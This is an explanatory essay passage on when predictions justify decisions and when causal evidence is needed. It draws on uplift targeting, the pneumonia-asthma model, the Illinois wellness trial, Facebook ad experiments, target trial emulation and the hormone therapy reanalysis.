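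The customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the ones an offer would persuade to stay. Choosing customers by estimated response instead of risk cut the proportion who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting customers at the highest risk increased the number who left. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a similar result from a service provider's randomised experiment. Customers with very low retention scores reacted badly to messages meant to keep them, and may have found the messages intrusive.

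*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two experiments in New York in which a university texted and emailed some students reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Starting with students who had a middling chance of applying worked best. Concentrating on those least likely to apply, as a college with limited time might well do, worked very poorly. Reminding half of the students under the paper's preferred policy would have achieved about three quarters of the benefit of reminding everyone.

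Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, explain why people with a middling chance of acting can be the easiest to influence. In their model, a person acts if her inclination, μ, plus a random amount passes a threshold, and a reminder adds a fixed amount, δ, to her inclination. The reminder therefore raises her chance of acting by F(μ + δ) − F(μ), where F converts inclination into a probability. If F is the standard logistic curve and δ is 0.5, a reminder raises a 5% chance of acting to 8%, a 50% chance to 62% and a 95% chance to 97%. The gain for the person at 50% is about four times the gain for the person at 5%, who seems to need the reminder most.

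The model also suggests how much experimental data a company needs. A small experiment can show how strong the push is, and therefore which part of the ranking to treat first. It can take far more data to learn how differently people with the same predicted chance respond. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, estimating individual effects improved a campaign aimed at the top 1% of users after the advertiser had treated only a few thousand people, but brought no detectable gain to a campaign aimed at the top half even after 8.3 million had been treated.

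So predictions are sometimes a good guide to whom to treat. Criteo's worked well and the retention scores worked badly, but nothing in either set of predictions showed which would happen. An employer who enrols the employees with the highest predicted medical costs is assuming, as the phone company did, that the people with the highest predicted risk will respond most to treatment.

### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

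A forecast can also fail in a decision that seems to need only a forecast, as carrying an umbrella does. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large healthcare project from the mid-1990s in which researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. One of the project's models produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

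The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. Without that treatment, their risk was much higher. A hospital that sent them home because the model rated them low-risk would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had surely learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they judged the networks too dangerous to use on patients and chose a simpler model. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It also rated asthma patients as low-risk, and did the same for patients with chronic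 lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too received earlier and more intensive care.

Whether the model is wrong depends on who is using it. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that a pneumonia model of this kind is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know how many asthma patients will die under the usual care. The doctor is deciding whether to withhold that care, and the records contain few patients who went without it.

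A hospital that introduces a model and checks only whether its predictions remain accurate can miss serious harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer, and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

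The table uses invented numbers for the example, with the same number of patients in each of the two groups. The usual measure of how well a model separates patients is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the model rates a random patient who survived above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
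|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months, and the model's AUC goes up. The prediction that these patients would do badly contributed to the extra deaths. The reverse can also happen. If doctors give an effective drug to the people a model rates most likely to have a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, which will make the model look less accurate.

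A different check, calibration, tests whether the model's predicted percentages match what happens, and it would catch the problem in the table. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 30% did, so it is no longer calibrated. But good calibration is not a sign of success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome.

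Their proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the results do not show how often this kind of harm occurs. Some harmful models would also be noticed. If a hospital had sent pneumonia patients with asthma home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and the model's accuracy would have fallen. It is safer to check patients' outcomes than the accuracy of predictions, ideally by giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) applies similar reasoning to public services, treating the introduction of a predictive system as a change of policy that officials should compare with how they made decisions before.

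### Acting on weak evidence when little is at stake

The second argument accepts that buying a wellness programme is a bet on a causal effect, and asks how good the odds have to be. Suppose again that the programme costs $600 a head. If the $2,400 gap is entirely causal, each new participant saves $2,400, and if it is entirely due to confounding, she saves nothing. With a probability p that the gap is causal, the expected gain per head is:

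p × $2,400 − $600

The expected gain is zero when p, the chance that the programme works, is 600/2,400, or 25%. An employer who thinks that chance is 40% should expect to gain $360 a head by buying the programme, even though it probably won't work. Waiting for proof also costs money, because if the programme does work, each year without it means higher bills.

How sure the employer needs to be depends on the size of the effect. If a working programme would save only $1,200, the employer needs to be 50% sure that it works, and if it would save less than $600, it isn't worth buying even if it is certain to work. In practice, the gap is likely to be partly causal and partly due to confounding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the programme saves $2,400, a 30% chance that it saves $800 and a 60% chance that it saves nothing. The employer is 40% sure that it saves something, but the expected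 saving is only $480, so buying it would be a mistake. The 25% is therefore best understood as the share of the gap that has to be causal on average, across everything the employer thinks possible.

Possible harm raises the break-even probability further. Health screening, for example, might lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. If there is a 10% chance that the programme adds $1,200 per person to medical costs, the break-even probability rises from 25% to 30%. Even a cheap, well-meant action can do harm. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports an experiment in which a company encouraged customers to switch to the price plan that would cost them least. Over three months, 10% of the customers who received this advice left, compared with 6% of those who did not.

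A pilot can be worth running even when enrolling everyone at once would lose money on average. Suppose a programme costs $600 per employee per year, and a firm with 1,000 employees thinks there is a 20% chance that it saves $2,400 per employee and an 80% chance that it saves nothing. Enrolling everyone for a year would lose an expected $120,000, while enrolling 100 people would lose an expected $12,000. If the pilot showed that the programme worked, the firm could enrol everyone the following year and gain $1.8 million. A 20% chance of that gain is worth $360,000, so the pilot is worth $348,000 after subtracting its expected loss.

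This calculation assumes that the pilot's result is correct. A single $50,000 operation changes the average cost of 100 people by $500, which is nearly as much as the fee, so a pilot of that size could easily give the wrong result. The firm also needs a fair comparison group, since comparing volunteers with everyone else would show much the same gap as before even if the programme failed. Being able to reverse an action is likewise useful only if someone would notice that it had failed. An employer can cancel a wellness contract at the end of any year, but will have no reason to if the programme appears to be saving money.

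The probability is the weakest part of the calculation. It can't come from the correlation, so it has to come from knowledge of how people join and what similar programmes have achieved. In the University of Illinois trial, participants already had lower costs before the programme began, which is a strong reason to put the causal share of the gap well below 25%. The calculation is still useful because it shows the employer how convincing the evidence has to be. An AI assistant that recommends a programme could include the break-even figure, so that the employer has something specific to disagree with.

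### A test for forecast decisions

Kleinberg's formula suggests first asking whether a recommended action would still be worth taking if it had no effect on the predicted outcome. Carrying an umbrella would be, but the rain dance, the retention offer and a wellness programme bought to save money would not. Those three are intervention decisions, so the person making them needs evidence of an effect.

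The pneumonia case would pass that test, because sending low-risk patients home was meant to free hospital beds, not to change who died. So it is also necessary to ask whether the action could change the outcome anyway, for instance by taking away something that people in the records had. A forecast is enough for a decision if the action is worthwhile without changing the outcome and is also unlikely to change it.

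| Decision | Worth doing if it doesn't change the outcome? | Could it change the outcome anyway? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aside money for next year's medical bills | Yes | No | A forecast |
| Setting insurance prices from pneumonia risk under usual care | Yes | Hardly | A forecast |
| Sending low-risk pneumonia patients home | Yes | Yes, by removing their care | Evidence of the effect |
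| Sending an offer to customers likely to leave | No | – | Evidence of the effect |
| Buying a wellness programme to reduce medical bills | No | – | Evidence of the effect |

The test requires no statistics, but answering the second question requires some knowledge of how the people in the records were treated. The pneumonia researchers noticed a problem because they could read the model's rule about asthma, but they could explain it only because they knew that hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. When a decision needs evidence of an effect, the break-even calculation shows how strong that evidence has to be. For a cheap programme with a large possible saving, it may not have to be very strong.

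## The view that causal claims need experiments

An employer who buys a wellness programme to cut medical bills needs evidence that it has that effect. On the strictest view, the evidence must come from a comparison in which chance, or something close to it, decided who received the treatment. Without such a comparison, even a very large sample shows only a correlation. People who hold this view accept that an observational study may happen to give the right answer. But they argue that nobody can tell when it has, because researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have thought of and measured. An experimenter doesn't need a complete list of what affects medical bills, because she knows that chance decided who joined the programme.

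### What drawing lots does

Let Y₁ be what an employee would cost in the programme and Y₀ what she would cost outside it. The gap in average cost between participants and non-participants has two parts:

gap = average (Y₁ − Y₀) of participants + (average Y₀ of participants − average Y₀ of non-participants)

The first part is the programme's effect on the people who joined, and the second is how much the two groups would have differed without it. In the invented firm, where 500 employees with healthy habits cost $2,000 each and 500 without them cost $6,000 each, the first part is zero and the second accounts for the entire −$2,400.

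Now suppose the firm draws lots for 500 places. Healthy habits can't influence the draw, so employees with and without them have the same one-in-two chance of a place. Averaged over all possible draws, each group contains 250 employees with healthy habits and 250 without, and the second part of the gap is zero. Randomisation deals with confounders that nobody has measured in the same way, because a family history of heart disease or an undiagnosed illness can't influence the draw either.

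The firm gets only one draw, though, and it may be an unlucky one. In about 95% of draws, between 235 and 265 of the 500 places go to employees with healthy habits, so a useless programme appears to save or cost up to $240 a head. In a firm of 20 people with the same mix of habits and ten places, 18% of draws produce a false gap of $1,600 or more. But researchers know the odds of a lottery, unlike those of confounding, so they can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. Recruiting four times as many people halves that likely gap.

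Drawing lots protects the comparison only if researchers also keep the groups as drawn. If they compare the people who came to the classes with everyone else, differences in healthy habits can again affect the result. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing everyone who was offered a place, including those who never came, with everyone who wasn't. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

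### The Illinois trial

In July 2016, Jones and colleagues invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois to fill in a survey about their health and work, and 4,834 did so. The researchers then randomly chose 3,300 of them for a new wellness programme. It offered a health screening, an online questionnaire about health risks and classes such as tai chi and weight management, with paid time off and cash rewards. The other 1,534 could not take part. The researchers compared the two groups on 34 characteristics that they had not used to organise the draw. The groups differed at the 10% significance level on two of these, when chance alone would produce about three such differences.

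In the first year, 56% of the 3,300 completed the screening and the questionnaire. The researchers could therefore set the control group aside and compare employees who took part with those who had the same offer but didn't, as a company selling such a programme might. Participants' medical spending was $137 a month lower. The researchers then adjusted for differences between the two groups, using software that chose from a long list of variables including earlier spending, age, salary, smoking and exercise. The gap shrank only to $104 a month, or about $1,250 a year, for a programme that cost $271 per participant.

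In the randomised comparison, by contrast, employees who received the offer cost $10.80 a month more than the control group. Many of them never took part, so that figure understates any effect on those who did. Scaling it up gives an extra $17.70 a month per participant, a difference that chance could easily produce.

| First-year outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Same, after adjustment | Randomised comparison |
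|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 |
| Left the university | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Visits to the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Ran in a local race | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | +0.3 points |
| Had ever had a health screening | +7.3 points | +6.1 points | +6.0 points |

Points are percentage points. In the last column, only the screening result is too large to attribute to chance, and it shows that the trial could detect a real effect. The gym figures show where the false effects came from, since participants were already going about two more times a year than non-participants before the programme began.

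A programme with "no significant effect" on spending may still have saved money. Jones and colleagues also ran the analysis with the largest 1% of bills capped, so that a few patients could not dominate the result. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of offering the programme then ran from a saving of $21 a month to an extra cost of $55. A saving of $21 a month is $252 a year, and the offer cost about $152 per employee, not counting paid time off, so the trial does not rule out that the programme paid for itself. But it makes the large savings reported in earlier research very hard to believe, because its intervals for medical spending and absence from work excluded 94 of 112 earlier estimates.

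Over 30 months, uncapped spending was $75 a month lower among employees with the offer than in the control group, though chance could explain the difference. With the cap, it was $6 a month higher. Even with insurance records for more than 3,000 people, a few very large bills could make the programme appear to save money.

### Why more data did not rescue Facebook's advertisers

One answer to the Illinois result is that the researchers adjusted for the wrong things, and that richer records would have removed the false saving. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested that idea with some of the richest records available. It used 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020, with a median of about 7.3 million users each. Facebook withheld the advert from a random control group in each one, so the true effect was known within the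 limits of chance.

The researchers then left the control group out and compared eligible users who saw the advert with eligible users who didn't, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. They had over 5,000 characteristics for each user, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how the user would respond. One method, matching, grouped users by their predicted chance of seeing the advert and compared users within each group. The other, double machine learning, predicted both who would see the advert and who would respond, then tested whether the errors in the two predictions were related.

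The table gives the median "lift", the percentage by which the advert increased each response.

| Response | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

If an advertiser needed a 10% lift in purchases to cover its costs, either method would typically have led it to buy the campaign and lose money.

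Employees at Illinois selected themselves, whereas a predictive system did most of the selecting on Facebook. Each time a space for an advert comes up, the system holds an auction that takes account of the advertiser's bid and the user's estimated chance of responding. People who were likely to buy anyway are therefore more likely to see the advert. Platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction, so Gordon and colleagues call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They mention a 2021 study by Tunuguntla in which an observational method did match an experiment, using detailed records of the bids that helped determine who saw the advert.

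An employer could be misled in the same way if it lets a model choose whom to invite to a wellness programme and later compares the invited with the rest. We can't tell from two cases how often careful adjustment fails, and the record in medicine is more mixed. Hormone therapy is the most famous dispute there. But in the two cases above, the researchers had better data than an employer is likely to have, and the error was still large enough to reverse the decision.

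### When something close to chance did the choosing

Sometimes an accident or an administrative rule divides people into groups almost as well as an experimenter would. Researchers call this a natural experiment. Each kind of natural experiment depends on an assumption that a reader can state in plain words.

Lotteries come closest to a trial. Oregon used one to allocate eligibility for Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Daw and Sacarny write in *Causation is not correlation* that researchers who followed up the entrants showed that Medicaid increased emergency department visits and voting. The draw must be fair, and researchers must compare everyone who won with everyone who lost. To estimate the effect of having insurance, rather than of winning, they must also assume that winning affected people only by getting them insured.

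Researchers can also estimate an effect from a cut-off rule. Suppose a firm offers its programme only to employees whose blood pressure is 140 or higher. Readings vary by a few points from hour to hour, so whether an employee measures 139 or 141 is largely luck, and researchers can compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. This works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody can manipulate which side a reading falls on. It would fail if doctors also started prescribing drugs at 140, or if a nurse rounded up readings for colleagues who wanted to join. Even a sound comparison gives the effect only for people near 140, and may not apply to those at 180.

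Staggered roll-outs rely most heavily on assumptions. Suppose a company starts its programme at one warehouse a year before another. Costs at the first warehouse fall from $5,000 a head to $4,700, while costs at the second rise from $4,000 to $4,100. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other, which gives a saving of $400 a head. The warehouses can start with different costs, but the method assumes that their costs would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Similar trends in earlier years make this assumption more plausible but can't prove it. If the company chose the first warehouse because its costs had just risen sharply, regression to the mean would produce a fall there anyway.

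*Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* describes a further problem that arises when sites start at different times and the effect changes over time. Suppose the programme saves $400 a head in its first year at any site and $800 in its second. When the second warehouse joins, a year after the first, its costs fall by $400 a head, but costs at the first warehouse also fall by a further $400. An analyst who uses the first warehouse as the comparison will conclude that the programme has no effect. The analyst has to compare the second warehouse with sites that have not started yet.

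Researchers commonly label roll-out studies "quasi-experimental", which makes them sound nearly as good as trials. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that a study doesn't earn that label just because its method can be said to adjust for unmeasured confounding. On the strict view this is right, because the order in which managers choose sites is seldom close to random. If the company drew lots for the order, the roll-out would be a randomised trial.

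### Who decided?

A reader can check a causal claim by asking who or what decided which people got the treatment. If it was a random draw, the comparison should be read as causal, subject to its size and to who dropped out. If it was a cut-off or a date, the reader should ask what else changed at that point. If the people themselves decided, or a doctor, a manager or a predictive model decided for them, the strict view treats the result as a correlation. The AI assistant's argument for the wellness programme fails this test because employees chose whether to take part.

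The question of whether people were assigned at random applies to the comparison behind the claim, not to the study it came from. A salesman could truthfully say that in a large randomised trial at the University of Illinois, participants' medical spending was $137 a month lower than non-participants'. But people chose whether to participate, so that comparison wasn't randomised.

Some studies have no untreated group for comparison. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* reports on a workplace programme for healthcare staff in the United Arab Emirates, whose participants lost weight and became fitter over 90 days. Everyone in the study took part in the programme, so nobody knows how much they would have changed without the programme. The paper calls for randomised trials to confirm the findings, but it also suggests that employers could "pilot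 and scale" such programmes. An AI summary could easily repeat that suggestion without mentioning that the findings still need to be confirmed.

### Questions that no trial can answer, and trials that fail

Many important causal questions can't be studied with experiments. Nobody could ethically make a random half of a group of teenagers smoke for forty years, yet hardly anyone doubts that smoking causes lung cancer. Daw and Sacarny, who regard trials as the gold standard, say that they are very rare in social and health policy because it is hard to randomise something like a new way of paying doctors. A defender of the strict view can look for natural experiments, or break the question into parts that a trial can test. If neither works, she has to call the claim unproven, which would be a bad mistake in the case of smoking. Experiments therefore can't be the only route to causal knowledge.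 This objection is much weaker for the wellness programme, because an employer with too few places for everyone can draw lots for them.

The employer's main difficulty is having too few employees to test. If medical bills vary as much as they did at Illinois, a firm that randomised 200 employees could distinguish a saving from chance only if it were roughly $360 a month per person, over 60% of the average bill. Capping the largest bills would reduce the figure to about $145, still a quarter of the average, so most firms could not settle the question themselves even if they randomised perfectly.

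Large trials can go wrong as well. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *Is the JAMA opening up their language for causal effects?*, notes that a trial can give invalid results if certain kinds of patients drop out, or if the people judging the outcome know who received the treatment. He asks how anyone can tell good trials from bad ones if being a trial is the only criterion for a causal claim. Part of the answer is that readers can check for many of these faults. At Illinois, 64.6% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 61.5% of those with the offer, so Jones and colleagues suggest giving less weight to results from that survey. Their spending figures, however, come from insurance records, and enrolment in the insurance plan was nearly identical in the two groups.

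Unpublished trials are harder to check for. The Illinois results rule out 21 of 22 estimates from earlier trials of wellness programmes, and confounding can't explain the discrepancy because those trials were randomised too. Jones and colleagues suspect publication bias. In their analysis of earlier wellness studies of all kinds, studies without a significant result appeared only a third as likely to be published as those reporting significant savings. A single favourable trial in a brochure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

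Even a sound result may not apply to a different workplace. Only 39% of the university's invited employees joined the study, and they had lower medical bills than the rest. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a different programme, or one that attracted different people, might do better. A second trial, by Song and Baicker, randomised whole worksites in a different population and found no effect on medical spending after 18 months, which makes the Illinois result less likely to be peculiar to that university.

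### Why some journals reserve the word "effect"

Some leading medical journals follow the strict view in their house style. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reports that JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, allows causal language only for randomised trials, and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it for observational studies. Paul Ruich, a manuscript editor, describes constantly changing "the effect of this on that" to "the association of this with that" in *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals* (AMA Style Insider). Authors who object may argue in their discussion section that the association might be causal, but they can't present causation as a finding.

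The case for such a rule is that busy readers, such as doctors, should be able to see "effect" in a title and assume, without reading the methods, that confounding is not the explanation. The rule also limits what a press release can quote, and *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* notes that press releases and news coverage can make findings seem more certain than they are. If papers followed the rule consistently, a language model trained on them could at least learn from a reliable difference in wording.

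In practice, the choice of verb is a weak signal. Haber's reviewers found that "associate" was the most common linking word even in trials, and many of them read a causal meaning into it. Changing the verb also doesn't alter the advice. Reinhammar and Waernbaum describe a study of patients with multiple sclerosis that found no significant association between the patients' drugs and the severity of COVID-19. It concluded that this reinforced the recommendation to keep taking the drugs, which is a claim about what the drugs do.

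The rule can also hide good evidence. Daw and Sacarny complain that JAMA and its sister journals have applied it to new analyses of old trials. One paper used a 1990s experiment that randomly assigned housing vouchers to families, and found signs that children whose families received vouchers spent less time in hospital as they grew up. Its title refers to the "association" of vouchers with hospital use, as it would if the families had chosen for themselves.

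Editors have begun to reconsider this view. In 2024 JAMA published *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* by Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, who still prefer trials but argue that a well-conducted observational study may support a causal interpretation if strong assumptions hold. In *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth (2026) write that a few journals, including *The BMJ*, now decide case by case. Feeney and colleagues think researchers asking a causal question should say so and state the assumptions their answer needs, because writing about associations instead obscures their question.

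## The view that observational studies can support causal claims

Hernán, Robins, Pearl and many other researchers think that a causal question can have a good answer even without random assignment. They want researchers to ask a precise question, state the assumptions behind the answer, and try to find out whether those assumptions are wrong. For example, if participants and non-participants with the same habits would have had the same medical bills without an employer's programme, then the remaining difference in their bills is the programme's effect. An employer who doubts the result can dispute that assumption.

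Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo built their proposal for medical journals around six questions: what the causal question is, what quantity would answer it, what the study's design is, what causal assumptions the study makes, how the data can answer the question in principle and in practice, and whether a causal interpretation is tenable. For the wellness programme, the causal question might be whether joining in January lowers an employee's medical costs over the next twelve months, compared with not joining. The quantity would be the difference in average cost per employee. Answering the last question takes judgement, because data alone can almost never verify the assumptions. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo do not expect most observational studies to pass.

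### Asking the causal question openly

In February 2026, *The BMJ* published a guide by Labrecque and Kezios, *How and when to use causal and associational language*. As Feeney and colleagues summarise it, the guide asks researchers with a causal question to report an estimated effect and its assumptions instead of an association. It also distinguishes the true effect from the number that researchers compute. In the invented firm, the computed number is $2,400 and the true effect is zero. Anyone who took the $2,400 as the effect would be falsely assuming that participants and non-participants were alike.

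Researchers often reveal a causal aim by adjusting for confounders. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* points out that anyone interested only in an association could compute the correlation and stop. Calling the adjusted result an "association" protects it from criticism. If a paper claims only that joining and low costs go together, a reviewer can't object that healthier employees were more likely to join, because the claim would still be true. Readers then have to decide whether the link is causal. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compares diabetes guidelines with the research they cite, and describes guideline writers having to make this decision.

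Readers may remember the word "effect" and forget the assumptions it depends on. Journals that reserve causal wording for trials are trying to prevent this, and a chatbot asked for a plain-language summary could easily leave the assumptions out. But avoiding causal wording hasn't solved the problem, because many readers already take "associated" to imply a cause. An explicit causal claim at least gives them some assumptions to check.

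### Writing down the trial

A target trial is the randomised trial that researchers would run if they could. They write its plan first, then reproduce each part as closely as they can from existing records. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use this method to find mistakes in a study's design. The table applies it to an invented brochure for a wellness programme that employees can join at any time of year.

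| Part of the plan | The trial an employer would want | The brochure's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Everyone employed on 1 January who has never been in the programme | Everyone still employed on 31 December, including long-standing members |
| Courses of action | Joining in January, or not joining that year | Having completed the programme by December, or not |
| Start of follow-up | 1 January | 1 January, whenever the employee joined |
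| Outcome | All medical costs over 12 months | All medical costs over 12 months |

The outcome matches, but the other three rows do not. The brochure leaves out employees who left during the year, perhaps because they were ill. Its long-standing members are people who stayed because the programme suited them. It also groups people by whether they completed the programme, which nobody could have known on 1 January.

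Counting from the wrong start time can make a programme look beneficial when it has no effect. Suppose the company selling the programme also claims that it keeps staff from leaving. A firm has 1,000 employees on 1 January, and 10% of the remaining staff leave in each half of the year, whether or not they are in the programme. On 1 July, half of the remaining 900 join. The seller starts counting on 1 January and calls anyone who joined during the year a participant. By that count, 45 of the 450 participants left (10%), compared with 145 of the 550 others (26%).

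The whole difference comes from the 100 people who left before July, who all count as non-participants because they never had a chance to join. Participants had to stay until July to join, so none of them could have left before then. Epidemiologists call such a period "immortal time" because, in studies of survival, the treated patients cannot die during it. If the company started counting on 1 July, it would find that 45 out of 450 people left in each group. There is no confounding in this example, so adjusting for age, salary or healthy habits would not help.

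The same mistake occurs in medicine. Hansford and colleagues describe a comparison of surgery with no surgery for older people with lung cancer, in which patients could wait up to six months for an operation. If researchers follow patients from diagnosis and group them by whether they later had surgery, a patient who dies in the second month while waiting for an operation goes into the no-surgery group.

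Researchers have corrected several studies with this kind of flaw. The table shows hazard ratios, which compare the rate of an outcome in two groups. A ratio of 0.5 means one group has half the rate of the other, and 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Flawed design | Corrected design | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemotherapy for ovarian cancer | 0.56 | 1.12 | Compatible with the corrected result |
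| Shorter or longer chemotherapy for colon cancer | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Taking statins, and the risk of cancer | 0.23 (odds ratio, lung cancer) | 1.02 | No effect |

A second problem with the flawed statin study was that it included people who had already been taking the drugs for years. The exact match for colon cancer is partly luck, since the corrected estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 2.14. But in all three cases a large effect disappeared when researchers corrected the design.

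One way to correct the start time is to treat each month as the start of a new trial. In July's trial, the firm compares employees who join in July with those who have not joined by the end of the month, and follows both groups from then on. It does the same for every other month and pools the results. Another method is to copy each patient's record. For the lung cancer question, researchers put one copy in a "surgery within six months" group and the other in a "no surgery" group. When a patient has an operation, they remove her copy from the no-surgery group. If she is still waiting after six months, they remove her copy from the surgery group. A death in the second month, before any operation, then counts in both groups. Because the patients whose copies are removed may differ from the rest, the researchers give extra weight to similar patients who remain.

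Such flaws are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, report that 70% of a representative sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one bias caused by their design. The 2026 article puts the share at over 75%. By either figure, most of these studies had a problem that researchers could have avoided without collecting more data.

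The TARGET statement, published in 2025, is meant to make these problems easier to spot. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes it as a 21-item checklist on which researchers set out each part of the target trial and how they reproduced it from their records. It also encourages them to state the main assumptions behind a causal interpretation. Lumbard (2025), in *Raising the bar for causal inference*, announced that *PLOS Medicine* would ask that new target trial studies follow it. The checklist covers reporting rather than quality, so a study could complete all 21 items and still have severe confounding, but readers could at least see when follow-up started.

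### The hormone therapy dispute

Hormone replacement therapy relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s, researchers began to think it might also protect the heart. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. In a 1998 summary of observational studies, the risk of coronary heart disease was about a third lower among women who took hormones.

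Some of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which had sent questionnaires to 121,700 American nurses every two years since 1976. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reported on 70,533 of these nurses who were postmenopausal. Women taking hormones had heart attacks or died of coronary disease at 0.54 times the rate of women of the same age who had never taken them. Hormone users tended to be leaner and smoke less, and adjusting for these and other risk factors raised the ratio to 0.61. Also adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64.

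The Women's Health Initiative then tested the treatment in a randomised trial, reported in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002). The trial recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and compared combined hormones with a placebo. It was planned to last eight and a half years, but the organisers stopped it after an average of 5.2 years because the risks outweighed the benefits. Women assigned to hormones had coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of those assigned to the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63.

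An obvious explanation is that women who chose hormones were healthier in ways the questionnaires missed. But the nurses' study also had a problem with its start time. It compared women already taking hormones with women who had never taken them, and it excluded women from later comparisons once they developed heart disease. If hormones are most dangerous soon after a woman starts them, the long-term users were the women who had got through that period. Hansford and colleagues call this "prevalent user bias". The questionnaires made it worse, because a woman who started hormones in March and had a heart attack in September, before the next questionnaire, would still count as a non-user. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could say little about the first months of treatment. Only nine coronary events occurred among women recorded as having taken hormones for less than a year.

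Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, including Grodstein and Manson, reanalyzed the nurses' data in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). They set up a sequence of imagined trials, each comparing women who had just started combined hormones with eligible women who had not. They kept women who started hormones in that group even if they later stopped, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. In the first two years, women who started hormones had 1.42 times the rate of coronary disease of those who had not. Over the whole follow-up, the ratio was 0.96.

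Hansford and colleagues describe this as an increased risk similar to the trial's, which overstates the evidence. The increase appears only in the first two years, and its confidence interval, from 0.92 to 2.20, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The reanalysis gives much better evidence that the apparent protection was false, since it moved the ratio from 0.61 to 0.96. Women stopping their hormones can't explain the change, because an analysis that allowed for this gave 0.98.

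Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference from the trial to the trial's shorter follow-up and to how long ago the women had gone through menopause. The ratio was 0.84 among nurses within ten years of menopause and 1.12 among the rest, though chance could explain that difference. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, and researchers still discuss whether starting earlier is safer.

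Much of the error disappeared when the team compared the right women from the right date, so the usual explanation, that unmeasured confounding misled the observational researchers, is at least incomplete. However, the team knew the trial's result before it started, which made this an easier test of the method than predicting an unknown result.

### Choosing what to adjust for

A target trial settles whom to compare and from when, but people still choose their own treatment, so researchers have to adjust for confounders. To decide which factors to adjust for, they can draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first directly affects the second. The invented firm's diagram has three arrows:

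- healthy habits → joining the programme
- healthy habits → medical costs
- joining the programme → medical costs

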